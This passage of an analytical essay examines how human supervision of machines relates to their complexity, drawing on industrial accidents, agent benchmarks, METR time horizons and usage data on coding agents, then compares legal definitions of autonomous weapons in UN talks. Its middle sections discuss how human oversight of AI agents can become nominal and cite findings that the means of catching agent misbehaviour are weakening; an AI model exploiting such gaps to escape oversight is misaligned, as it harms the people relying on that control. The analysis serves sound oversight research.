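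This is an imperfect example of a simple machine running unsupervised. The rule that failed was simple, but the router as a whole was complicated. Knight's staff could also stop the router, and eventually did, so they were on the loop in principle. However, nobody was checking the orders as they went out, and Scharre warns that a human on the loop may give little protection if the machine works much faster than people can react.

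The word "automated" was accurate, and the SEC does not suggest that it misled anyone at Knight. But a customer or an investor couldn't learn from the word whether anyone was watching the orders or how quickly that person could stop them. Those facts determined how much a missing counter would cost.

A person approving each order would have been far too slow for Knight's business. The SEC's criticisms point instead to simple automatic checks that could have limited the damage, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or one that blocked new orders once the firm reached a financial limit.

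That remedy works only if somebody makes sure the second machine is in working order. The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri pumped water up to a mountaintop reservoir, which filled automatically each night, the Southeast Missourian reported. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) examines the reservoir's collapse in December 2005. The owner had not firmly anchored the pipe holding the water-level sensors to the reservoir wall, because bolts would have pierced a new lining. The pipe moved, and the sensors read too low. The backup probes that should have stopped the pumps were too high for the water to reach.

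According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, water overflowed for six or seven minutes before the last pump stopped. The wall gave way, and the reservoir emptied through a state park in about 25 minutes, injuring five people. An operator at another dam could have stopped the pumps earlier, but the water level on the operator's display came from the same faulty sensors.

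## Whether supervision and complexity vary independently

The operator who could have stopped the pumps at Taum Sauk supervised them only in name, because the display showed the wrong water level. Supervision of a sophisticated machine can be nominal even when all the equipment works, because a supervisor may see everything the machine does and still be unable to tell whether it is doing the right thing. If this is common, people will tend to lose control of machines as the machines become more complex, even though supervision and complexity are different things.

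Two measures can be independent in two senses. They are distinct in meaning if the value of one doesn't determine the value of the other. They are uncorrelated, roughly, if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Weight and size, for example, are distinct in meaning but correlated.

Scharre and Horowitz advise people to state supervision, complexity and function separately. This advice only requires the three to be distinct, and the thermostat in an empty house and the remotely piloted drone are enough to show that they are. A correlation between supervision and complexity matters to someone who has to guess one from the other, such as an insurer who knows that a firm uses a very sophisticated machine but not whether anybody checks its work. The insurer needs to know how common each combination is, which a few examples can't show.

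The answer also depends on what counts as supervision. Nominal supervision is the power an arrangement gives a person, such as the right to approve each action or the ability to stop the machine. Effective supervision is the person's chance of noticing a mistake and correcting it before it does harm. "In the loop" and "on the loop" describe nominal supervision, which a designer can set almost at will. Effective supervision also depends on what the person knows, how closely they pay attention and how much time they have.

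### When automation takes over more of the work

Human-factors researchers have studied effective supervision for decades, mostly with machines much simpler than today's AI. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in which people worked with different degrees of automation. The degree rises when a machine does more of the work within one of the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, or takes over a later stage. The meta-analysis covered performance while the automation worked, performance when it failed, the human's workload, and "situation awareness" (how well the human understood what was going on).

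With more automation, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall, though less strongly. But people coped worse when the automation failed, and they had less situation awareness. These losses were most likely when the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the spacecraft example, a computer that predicts which landing sites are within reach should therefore be less likely to cause these losses than one that also chooses the site.

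The meta-analysis is good evidence that people can keep the power to intervene while becoming worse at using it. It is weaker evidence about complexity, because it shows what happens when people hand over more of the work, and even a simple machine can have a high degree of automation. For example, a timer that opens a valve selects and carries out the action by itself. Complexity probably matters indirectly, since few people would let a machine choose a landing site if it couldn't compare sites.

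Jamieson and Skraaning found that such models predicted little in realistic simulators, which is a reason for caution. This may be because professional operators know their plant much better than volunteers know a laboratory task. If so, training could offset some of the loss.

### Autonomy as the hardest task an agent can finish

Some researchers define autonomy in terms of task complexity, so the two are necessarily linked. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measure an AI agent's autonomy by the most complex task it can reliably complete without human help. They collected 43 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) containing 72,342 tasks and analysed the available records of agents attempting them.

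To measure complexity, they group an agent's individual actions, such as clicks, into small steps that each serve a purpose, and then group those steps into larger ones. If an agent is making slides, a few clicks might change the colour theme. Changing the theme and adjusting the titles might together make up a larger step, editing the layout. The complexity of a piece of work is the number of the smallest of these steps it contains, so editing the layout would score 2.

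Wang and colleagues then calculate the agent's success rate, SR, at each level of complexity, k. The agent's autonomy is the highest level at which this rate reaches a chosen threshold, H:

Autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

Suppose an agent completes 90% of one-step tasks, 85% of two-step tasks and 60% of three-step tasks. With a threshold of 80%, its autonomy level is 2.

In most kinds of work, the records contained few or no tasks above level 6. Agents did best in software engineering, but even there their success rates fell sharply as complexity rose. They were better at self-contained work, such as processing information they already had, than at finding information or coordinating with others. Wang and colleagues suggest using the results to decide what to delegate. If an agent is unlikely to reach 80% on a whole programming task, the user can divide the task into simpler parts and delegate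 those.

They object to measuring complexity by human completion time, because it mixes the difficulty of a task with the ability of the people who do it. The same report would seem more complex if a slow writer set the standard. They also reject counting an agent's raw actions, since the number depends on the agent's tools. To check their own measure, they asked a language model to compare tasks at neighbouring levels. It judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

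Their measure has limits too. It counts steps, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that complexity also includes how the steps depend on one another and how much the surroundings change. The steps come from records of agents at work, so an agent's roundabout route may make a task look more complex. The formula also assumes that success falls steadily as complexity rises. If an agent completed 70% of two-step tasks but 82% of three-step tasks, it would be rated level 3 despite missing the threshold at level 2. This could happen, because agents had particular trouble with the simpler tasks that involved finding information or working with others.

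The definition of autonomy is the main problem for the question of independence. If autonomy is the highest complexity an agent can handle, autonomy and complexity are bound to be related, whatever people do with the agent. A firm could have someone approve the agent's every action without changing its autonomy level. Wang and colleagues have measured a capability, which helps a firm decide how much supervision an agent needs but doesn't measure the supervision it receives.

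### What METR's time horizon measures

METR uses the measure that Wang and colleagues object to. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the original paper on the method, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it usually pays skilled professionals to do each task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

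p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If the horizon were two hours and b were 1, the agent would have a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

In the original paper, the best models, such as OpenAI's o3, had horizons of around 110 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

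Human time is an imperfect measure of complexity because a job can be long without being intricate. METR limits this problem by requiring each task to be a unit of work that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. But human time still doesn't translate evenly into difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

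The objection about human ability also has some force. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. On the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated that an error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

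A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a human. METR says it is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete. A model's horizon is the same whether its users approve every command or leave it running overnight, so it does not show how closely people supervise agents in use.

### How closely people watch a coding agent

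Records of real use are better evidence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code and 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The interface data cover thousands of customers but show only isolated calls, while the Claude Code data show whole sessions from one product, used mostly for programming.

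In the interface data, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks involved a human in some way, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Supervision was therefore less common on complex tasks, but the relationship is too weak to infer supervision from complexity. If the 67% is right, someone who assumed that no human was involved in a tool call on a highly complex task would be wrong about two times in three.

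The 67% is probably too high, because Claude made these classifications and sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Because the comparison is between tasks, it shows that people were less involved in complex ones, but not that they supervised more sophisticated models less.

In Claude Code, whether supervision rises or falls with task complexity depends on how supervision is measured. Both the agent and its users stopped the work more often as tasks became more complex. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A person may therefore approve fewer individual actions on a hard job but discuss it with the agent more often. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be asking at the right moments.

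Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose, from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving actions in advance to watching and intervening, which is a move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

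The interruptions do suggest that some experienced users were watching, but a higher rate per turn does not necessarily mean closer supervision, because turns can contain different numbers of actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt led to about 5 actions in a typical novice's session and 12 in an expert's. "Expert" there means someone who understands the task, not someone who has used the tool for a long time. But if experienced users' turns were longer in the same proportion, interruptions would fall with experience, from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75.

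The longest turns also grew longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concludes that greater capability was not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious work.

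Anthropic also argues that users give models less freedom than the models could handle. For example, it compares METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own figure of about 42 minutes for the longest turns. But as Anthropic points out, the five hours are how long a person would take, while the 42 minutes are elapsed time. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the two figures could describe the same task.

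From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Capability rose as supervision fell, as it would if the two were correlated, but two trends over five months can't show that one caused the other.

### Capability as a ceiling on permission

An organisation can also create a correlation through its own rules. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at the oil company ExxonMobil that rates what an agent can do separately from what it may do. Like Feng and colleagues' work, it treats autonomy as something people decide, but it adds a scale for capability.

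| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or do simple reasoning when called | Carry out a small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people take all the actions |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Carry out a series of steps under supervision, with approval, a way to undo them or another safeguard |
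| 4 | Work out and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with people available for exceptions but not approving each step |
| 5 | Monitor, adapt and run an entire operation | Make and carry out decisions within policies set beforehand, without human intervention |

Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest permission it can have. They then lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

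One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole repair, so its capability is C4. But a badly chosen repair could corrupt other data, so the company limits its permission to A3, and a person approves the important actions. Another system, with capability C3, helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. The company limits its permission to A2 because a wrong decision about underground equipment could be dangerous and hard to reverse.

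These systems show that capability and permission are distinct, but the ceiling prevents them from being independent in practice. It allows only 15 of the 25 possible combinations of the two scales. If a company used all 15 equally often, the correlation between capability and permission would be 0.5, even if nobody had tried to give better agents more freedom. The actual correlation would depend on how often reviewers chose each combination, which two examples can't show.

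The ceiling is a sensible rule for deciding how much open-ended work to give an agent, but it doesn't describe machines in general, because a simple machine can do a simple job alone. A mechanical thermostat would be at C1 at best, which limits it to A1, yet it runs for weeks without anyone calling on it. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may have greater freedom "within a tightly constrained scope", which fits the thermostat better than their table does.

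### Supervision in name only

A critic who thinks supervision and complexity can't really be separated could object that all this concerns permission, which is easy to change. A company can always require a human to approve a machine's actions, but it can't make that human understand them. If the reviewer would approve a bad action as readily as a good one, the approval only adds a delay. A human who can't follow the work supervises it in name only, and fewer people can follow the work as it gets more complex.

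Suppose a coding agent rewrites a bank's payment software and asks an employee to approve 400 changes. Each change looks reasonable alone, but the 12th and the 350th together cause some customers to pay twice. To notice this, the employee would have to keep the whole design in mind, so they have little chance of preventing the error even though they are in the loop for every change. DiNapoli complains about operators who approve everything unread, but here supervision is likely to fail even though the employee reads every line.

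Some evidence supports the objection. Anthropic's June study looked at sessions in which something had gone wrong, such as a failed test. Only 4% of those with novice users ended in success that could be verified from the records, compared with 15% of those with experts. Novices and experts can use the same controls, so the difference suggests that the controls work better for people who understand the task. However, Claude judged expertise partly by whether users corrected it, which may exaggerate the difference. More generally, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening.

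Complexity can make supervision less effective, as the objection says, but people can still control some things they don't understand. Someone who can't read code can check whether a customer paid twice, and someone who doesn't know a trading program's strategy can set a spending limit that stops it. These methods work when people can judge the result or set a safe limit, which is easier in some fields than in others. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, whereas checking an agent's work in law or medicine may require as much expertise as doing it.

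A stop button can also protect people who don't know what has gone wrong, if stopping is safe. Pausing the coding agent before the bank installs its changes does no harm. Switching off an aircraft's flight controls during a landing could cause a crash, so the aircraft's supervisor would need to understand much more before intervening.

Simple machines can also have supervision in name only, as Taum Sauk shows. Complexity is therefore only one reason a supervisor may be ineffective. Others are poor displays, lack of time and boredom.

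The objection also depends on the distinction between supervision and complexity that it seems to undermine. To show that people supervise complex machines less effectively, someone has to measure the two separately and compare them. A single autonomy score that combined them couldn't show this relationship, and the double counting in ALFUS would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

### What data would settle the matter

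The correlation between supervision and complexity depends on which machines are surveyed, so researchers have to specify the machines before claiming one. If they included household appliances, they would find enormous numbers of simple machines that run alone, such as refrigerators and thermostats, and might conclude that complex machines get more supervision. They might conclude the opposite if they surveyed only AI agents.

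To test whether supervision and complexity vary independently for AI agents, researchers would need to measure four things on the same jobs: the complexity of the task, the sophistication of the agent, the user's power to intervene, and how often the user catches mistakes. Existing studies usually measure only one or two. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, suggests measuring the user's power to intervene by scoring an agent's oversight from the code that runs it. An evaluator could do this without testing how well the agent performs, so capability would be less likely to affect the score.

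The fourth measurement requires an experiment. Researchers could plant errors in the work of a simple agent and a sophisticated one, on both short and long tasks, and randomly assign users to approve each action or to watch with a stop button. The errors would have to be similarly serious in every condition, and the users would have to know the subject. If users who approved every action caught 80% of the errors in three-step tasks but only 30% in thirty-step tasks, effective supervision would depend on task complexity even though nominal supervision had stayed the same. If they caught about the same share in both, the case against independence would be much weaker. Comparing the two agents on the same tasks would show whether the agent's sophistication had a separate effect.

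Anthropic may already have data for a less controlled test. Its February study covers a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default, but from August 2026 most new sessions started in a mode that used an automated check instead. Sessions just before and after the change that used the same model for similar tasks would differ mainly in nominal supervision. If harmful mistakes became no more common, either the approvals had been catching few of them or the automated check was catching as many. To find out which, Anthropic would have to look at how often users had refused actions that would have caused harm.

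## Which meaning rules on autonomous weapons should use

A rule on autonomous weapons applies only to the weapons that fit its definition. Davison, writing for the Red Cross, counts land mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, while Scharre and Horowitz call them automatic. The disagreement does little harm in conversation, but in a treaty the choice of label could determine whether an army had to apply the new rules to its minefields.

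Governments have discussed rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They gave the detailed work to a Group of Governmental Experts.

### Four definitions and their key words

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, a comparison of national definitions, traces the most common definition to the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. That version defined autonomous weapons as those that can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by "a human operator". The Pentagon has since dropped "human", but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that it also defines an operator as a person. Under the directive, a weapon counts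 as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions instead of replacing them.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a similar definition, which Sari also quotes. It covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention".

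China's position paper of April 2018 defines lethal autonomous weapons much more narrowly, by five basic features. The weapons carry a large enough charge to kill, and no human intervenes or has control while they carry out the task. Nobody can stop them once they have started, and they kill regardless of conditions and targets. They also learn from their surroundings and expand their own abilities.

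The UN expert group adopted the newest wording by consensus on 4 September 2026. Under paragraph 25 of the group's report, a lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operating it. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, EJIL:Talk!, 2026) analyses this wording.

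| Definition | Words about human intervention | Words about sophistication or learning |
|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | "without further intervention by an operator" | None |
| ICRC | "without human intervention" | None |
| China (2018) | "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process"; no way to terminate it | Learns autonomously and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations" |
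| UN experts (2026) | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | None |

Only China's list includes how sophisticated the weapon is. Under the other three, a very simple device can qualify, unless "select" or "identify" is read as requiring a more complex machine. Sari notes that selecting, in everyday usage, requires alternatives, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some of them. A mine that explodes only when enough weight presses on it arguably does this, since a person would set it off and a hare would not. A lawyer who thinks that a spring cannot decide anything would disagree.

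The experts did argue over adding one of these verbs, "identify", to the definition, as Varella (2025) reports in *Make It or Break It*. If a soldier tells a weapon what a tank looks like, a government could claim that the soldier has identified the target, so the weapon falls outside the definition. The next draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), kept "identify" but closed this gap by including weapons whose target parameters are set by an operator. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes the Chair's presentation of the change.

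Before the group adopted the final text, the Chair put a further distinction on record, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning the attack have picked out, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category and it selects which members to attack, the weapon still meets the definition. The definition therefore covers a missile that an officer sends to find any tanks in a valley, but it may not cover one sent against six tanks beside a wood.

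The Pentagon makes nearly the same distinction. It calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This definition depends on the weapon's intended purpose. According to the Chair, the UN wording depends instead on what a system can do, and the group considered but did not adopt proposals based on intended purpose. A missile built to attack targets chosen by an operator, but also able to select its own, might therefore count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and as a lethal autonomous weapon under the UN wording.

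### Four weapons, four answers

The land mine is the simplest of four weapons that show what the definitions cover. Another is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy put into service in 1980 and more than twenty other states later adopted. Once the crew switches it to automatic, it searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, determines which are threats, fires, and checks whether it has hit them. The crew gives no input during the engagement but can switch the gun off.

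The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects a type of radar its operators programmed it to attack, then dives into it. Nobody approves the specific target. The fourth weapon is an imaginary drone that attacks vehicles without approval and changes how it recognizes enemy vehicles after every flight.

| Weapon | US directive | ICRC | China (2018) | UN experts (2026) |
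|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel land mine | No. The directive excludes mines by name. | Yes, as a rudimentary case. | No. It cannot learn. | Unclear. A pressure switch may not "identify" or "select" anything. |
| Phalanx gun | Yes, as a weapon under an operator's supervision. | Yes. | No. The crew can stop it, and it does not learn. | Yes. It can shoot down an aircraft with people aboard, even if its main job is stopping missiles. |
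| Harpy | Yes. | Yes. | No. It attacks only radars and does not learn. | Yes, if it chooses among radars. An attack on one radar that officers had picked is harder to classify. |
| Drone that learns in use | Yes. | Yes. | Only if nobody can stop it and it attacks regardless of the target. | Yes. |

Like the Harpy, the learning drone meets three of the four definitions because it chooses and attacks targets without approval. If it needed an operator's approval before every strike, it would meet none of the four, however much it learned.

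No existing weapon in the table meets all five of China's conditions. The mine comes closest and fails only because it does not learn. It kills whoever steps on it, and nobody can call it off from a distance. Few commanders would want a weapon that met all five conditions, since they could neither stop it nor choose its victims. In 2022 China used the same features to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it thought states should ban, and allowed for "acceptable" ones under human control. The list makes more sense as a description of what to ban than as a definition of autonomous weapons in general, but such a ban would still rule out very little.

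People who start from the same definition can still disagree about the mine. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, considered a draft resolution that quotes an older ICRC definition, "Any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions". The draft concludes that such weapons do not include "automatic systems", which would seem to exclude mines. Davison reads the ICRC's position as including them. So does Al Qubaisi (2025), whose *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* lists both anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among existing autonomous weapons.

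### Mines already have their own law

Two treaties govern mines whether or not anyone calls them autonomous. Amended Protocol II to the CCW, which states agreed in 1996, defines a mine by what sets it off, namely "the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". It permits mines but requires armies to record where they lay them and to clear them after the fighting. An anti-personnel mine that soldiers lay by hand must either be in a marked, fenced area that they monitor or destroy itself. At least 90% of self-destroying mines must do so within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that disables it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days.

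The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it, and it too defines them by their trigger. The ban applies if the victim sets off the device, whether the trigger is a spring or an advanced sensor that recognises footsteps, but not if a soldier watches the path and detonates the charge by remote control. The definition therefore depends on the human's role at the moment of the explosion, not on the machine's complexity.

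Existing law already gives people some protection from mines, which weakens the case for including them in a new agreement. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the Ottawa Convention, so they may still lay anti-personnel mines that satisfy the 1996 limits. A ban on autonomous weapons that covered mines would remove that freedom and give these states another reason to reject the ban. Drafters who want to avoid this can exclude mines by name, as the Pentagon does, without excluding every other simple weapon.

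The ICRC wants to extend the test in the mine treaties to other weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not risk unlawfully killing civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. The ban would cover both a crude heat sensor wired to a gun and a drone with the best available image recognition.

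### How much a definition should take in

Scharre and Horowitz argue that a definition that covers many existing weapons misses what is new. Since the Second World War, navies have had torpedoes that steer towards the noise of a ship, and the Phalanx is more than forty years old. People who worry about killer robots are rarely thinking of either. A government whose ships depend on the Phalanx is also unlikely to sign a ban that includes it.

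However, Scharre and Horowitz classify a weapon by whether a human has decided that its specific targets should be attacked, not by how intelligent the weapon is. Under their definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship an officer has chosen is not autonomous, but the Harpy is. The definition excludes many familiar weapons without anyone having to judge how sophisticated they are.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, objects to definitions that only highly sophisticated weapons would meet. The British definition requires a weapon to understand a commander's intent, and the Chinese one requires it to learn beyond human expectations. Such definitions exclude the weapons that armies are likely to field soon from the debate. Diplomats could spend years discussing machines that nobody has built while armies buy more weapons like the Harpy. A government could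 also publicly support a ban without giving up anything it owned or planned.

A defender of the high bar can reply that weapons below it are still subject to international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war and requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapons they use. This reply works only if existing law is enough for weapons that choose their own targets, and many governments say it is not.

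A better reply to Scharre and Horowitz from supporters of a wide definition is that a treaty does not have to ban everything it defines. It could ban some autonomous weapons and set conditions for the rest. The ICRC, for example, proposes that the rest be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and military radars. A Phalanx that fires at missiles could stay in service under this rule. The rule would exclude a weapon that attacked a bus because the bus had carried soldiers, since it might be carrying civilians again by the time of the strike.

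This reply is politically risky, because a government that accepts a wide definition has to trust later negotiators not to turn the conditions into a ban. A wide definition also needs a limit on what counts as part of a weapon. Earlier UN drafts required the components of a weapon system to be "functionally integrated". Sari explains that this excluded components such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final wording requires only that the components operate together. The Chair said this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a large network, sensors with only the potential to contribute to an attack might count as parts of a weapon, and states might have to review the sensors' legality as if they were weapons.

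Drafters can address learning in the rules instead of the definition. The December 2025 draft asked states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The Harpy would meet this requirement because its operators fix the kinds of radar it attacks. The imaginary drone would violate it if it started to treat tractors as tanks. If learning were part of the definition, the rules would still cover the drone, but none of them would apply to the Harpy.

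This is the better arrangement. The weapon's function and the operator's role determine whether the rules apply, and greater unpredictability brings stricter conditions.

### Regulating human control directly

A related proposal is to require human control over attacks, however complex the machine is. Campaigners, notably Article 36, call this "meaningful human control". Roff and Moyes listed its elements in a paper for a 2016 CCW meeting. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the paper, these include predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, and a capacity for timely human action and intervention.

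Under such a rule, governments would ask what a mine's users know about it and whether those users can still prevent an explosion. They could stop arguing about whether the mine is automatic or autonomous.

However, the proposal replaces one disputed term with another. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement", and suggests judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment. The Pentagon's directive uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves much to whoever decides what is appropriate.

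Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single strict standard may be unsuitable because milder control could be enough for some defensive weapons. A sailor who had to approve every burst from a Phalanx might be too slow to stop a missile. Amoroso and Tamburrini are equally critical of leaving a weapon unrestrained after someone activates it, especially among civilians.

The December draft tried to allow for such differences by requiring "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listing ways to achieve it. States would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They would also ensure that people could deactivate the weapon in time, or that it could destroy or disable itself. These measures resemble the 1996 rules on mines and fairly directly cover two of Cook's three factors, time and geography.

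Discernment is harder for a rule about control to cover, because it depends on what the weapon can tell apart. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to assess the machine's sophistication, but to decide whether people can rely on the machine for a particular attack, not to exempt it for being too simple.

Sari's work on targeting shows why limits set before launch may not be enough. The law requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. If they send a Harpy to find radars, they cannot finish this check beforehand, because nobody yet knows which radar it will find. They may know that most radars in the area belong to the enemy without knowing that one of them guides civilian aircraft. The ICRC suggests that people must complete the check before launch. Sari argues that the duty continues until the weapon has identified the actual target,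 which raises the question of whether a person or a machine carries it out.

Governments can also accept the word "control" while disagreeing about what it requires. In the session where the Chair explained paragraph 25, Türkiye said for the record that references to control and human judgement do not create a new legal standard or require constant, direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use.

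### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They did not decide whether the instrument would be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

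*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses reports by Politico and NPR to describe the week of talks. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations throughout, so the delegates continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted firm rules but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

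The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the states had not agreed to "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

In *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Liu (2025) listed the definition of these weapons among the main disagreements after the September 2025 session. A year later the expert group adopted a definition by consensus, but the states still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST, the remaining legal dispute was whether existing humanitarian law is sufficient.

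Russia's statement at a preparatory meeting, in the unofficial transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, supports this account. Russia welcomed the experts' report but said that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. A government with that position would oppose new limits under any of the four definitions.

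By September, 70 of the CCW's 128 members favoured negotiating on the basis of the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Under the consensus rule, that majority could not overrule the rest.

Military interests probably explain much of the resistance. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference. The legal arguments may still have been sincere. Russia also says these weapons can reduce the harm war does, and a government could believe that and also want the weapons for its own defence.

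The history of mines shows that a clear definition does not guarantee agreement. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the Ottawa Convention, citing the threat from Russia. They understood what an anti-personnel mine was but had decided that they might need such weapons.

Still, the consensus on paragraph 25 may be weaker than it looks, because governments gave up little by accepting it. The Chair called it a working characterization, and Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that it was only descriptive. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding treaty. Sari expects the unresolved questions to return in future negotiations. A government could then dispute the meaning of "identify" or "operating together" to protect a weapon it already owns. Negotiators could test for this by offering to exempt that weapon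 by name. If the government then accepted the definition, it had objected only to the weapon being covered, which drafting can address. If it still refused, better wording would be unlikely to change its mind.

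## What labels do in driving, machinery and AI law

Engineers and regulators who deal with cars share a published scale, which the diplomats in Geneva lacked. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers, sorts driving systems into six levels according to which duties the driver keeps and which the system takes over. But car buyers mostly see brand names instead of levels, and the laws on machinery and AI use other tests.

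### Which duties pass from driver to car

SAE divides driving into steering, controlling the speed, and watching the road and responding to events. It adds the "fallback", which is what a person or the system does after a failure or when the car reaches conditions the system can't handle. Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task at any level of automation.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
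|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
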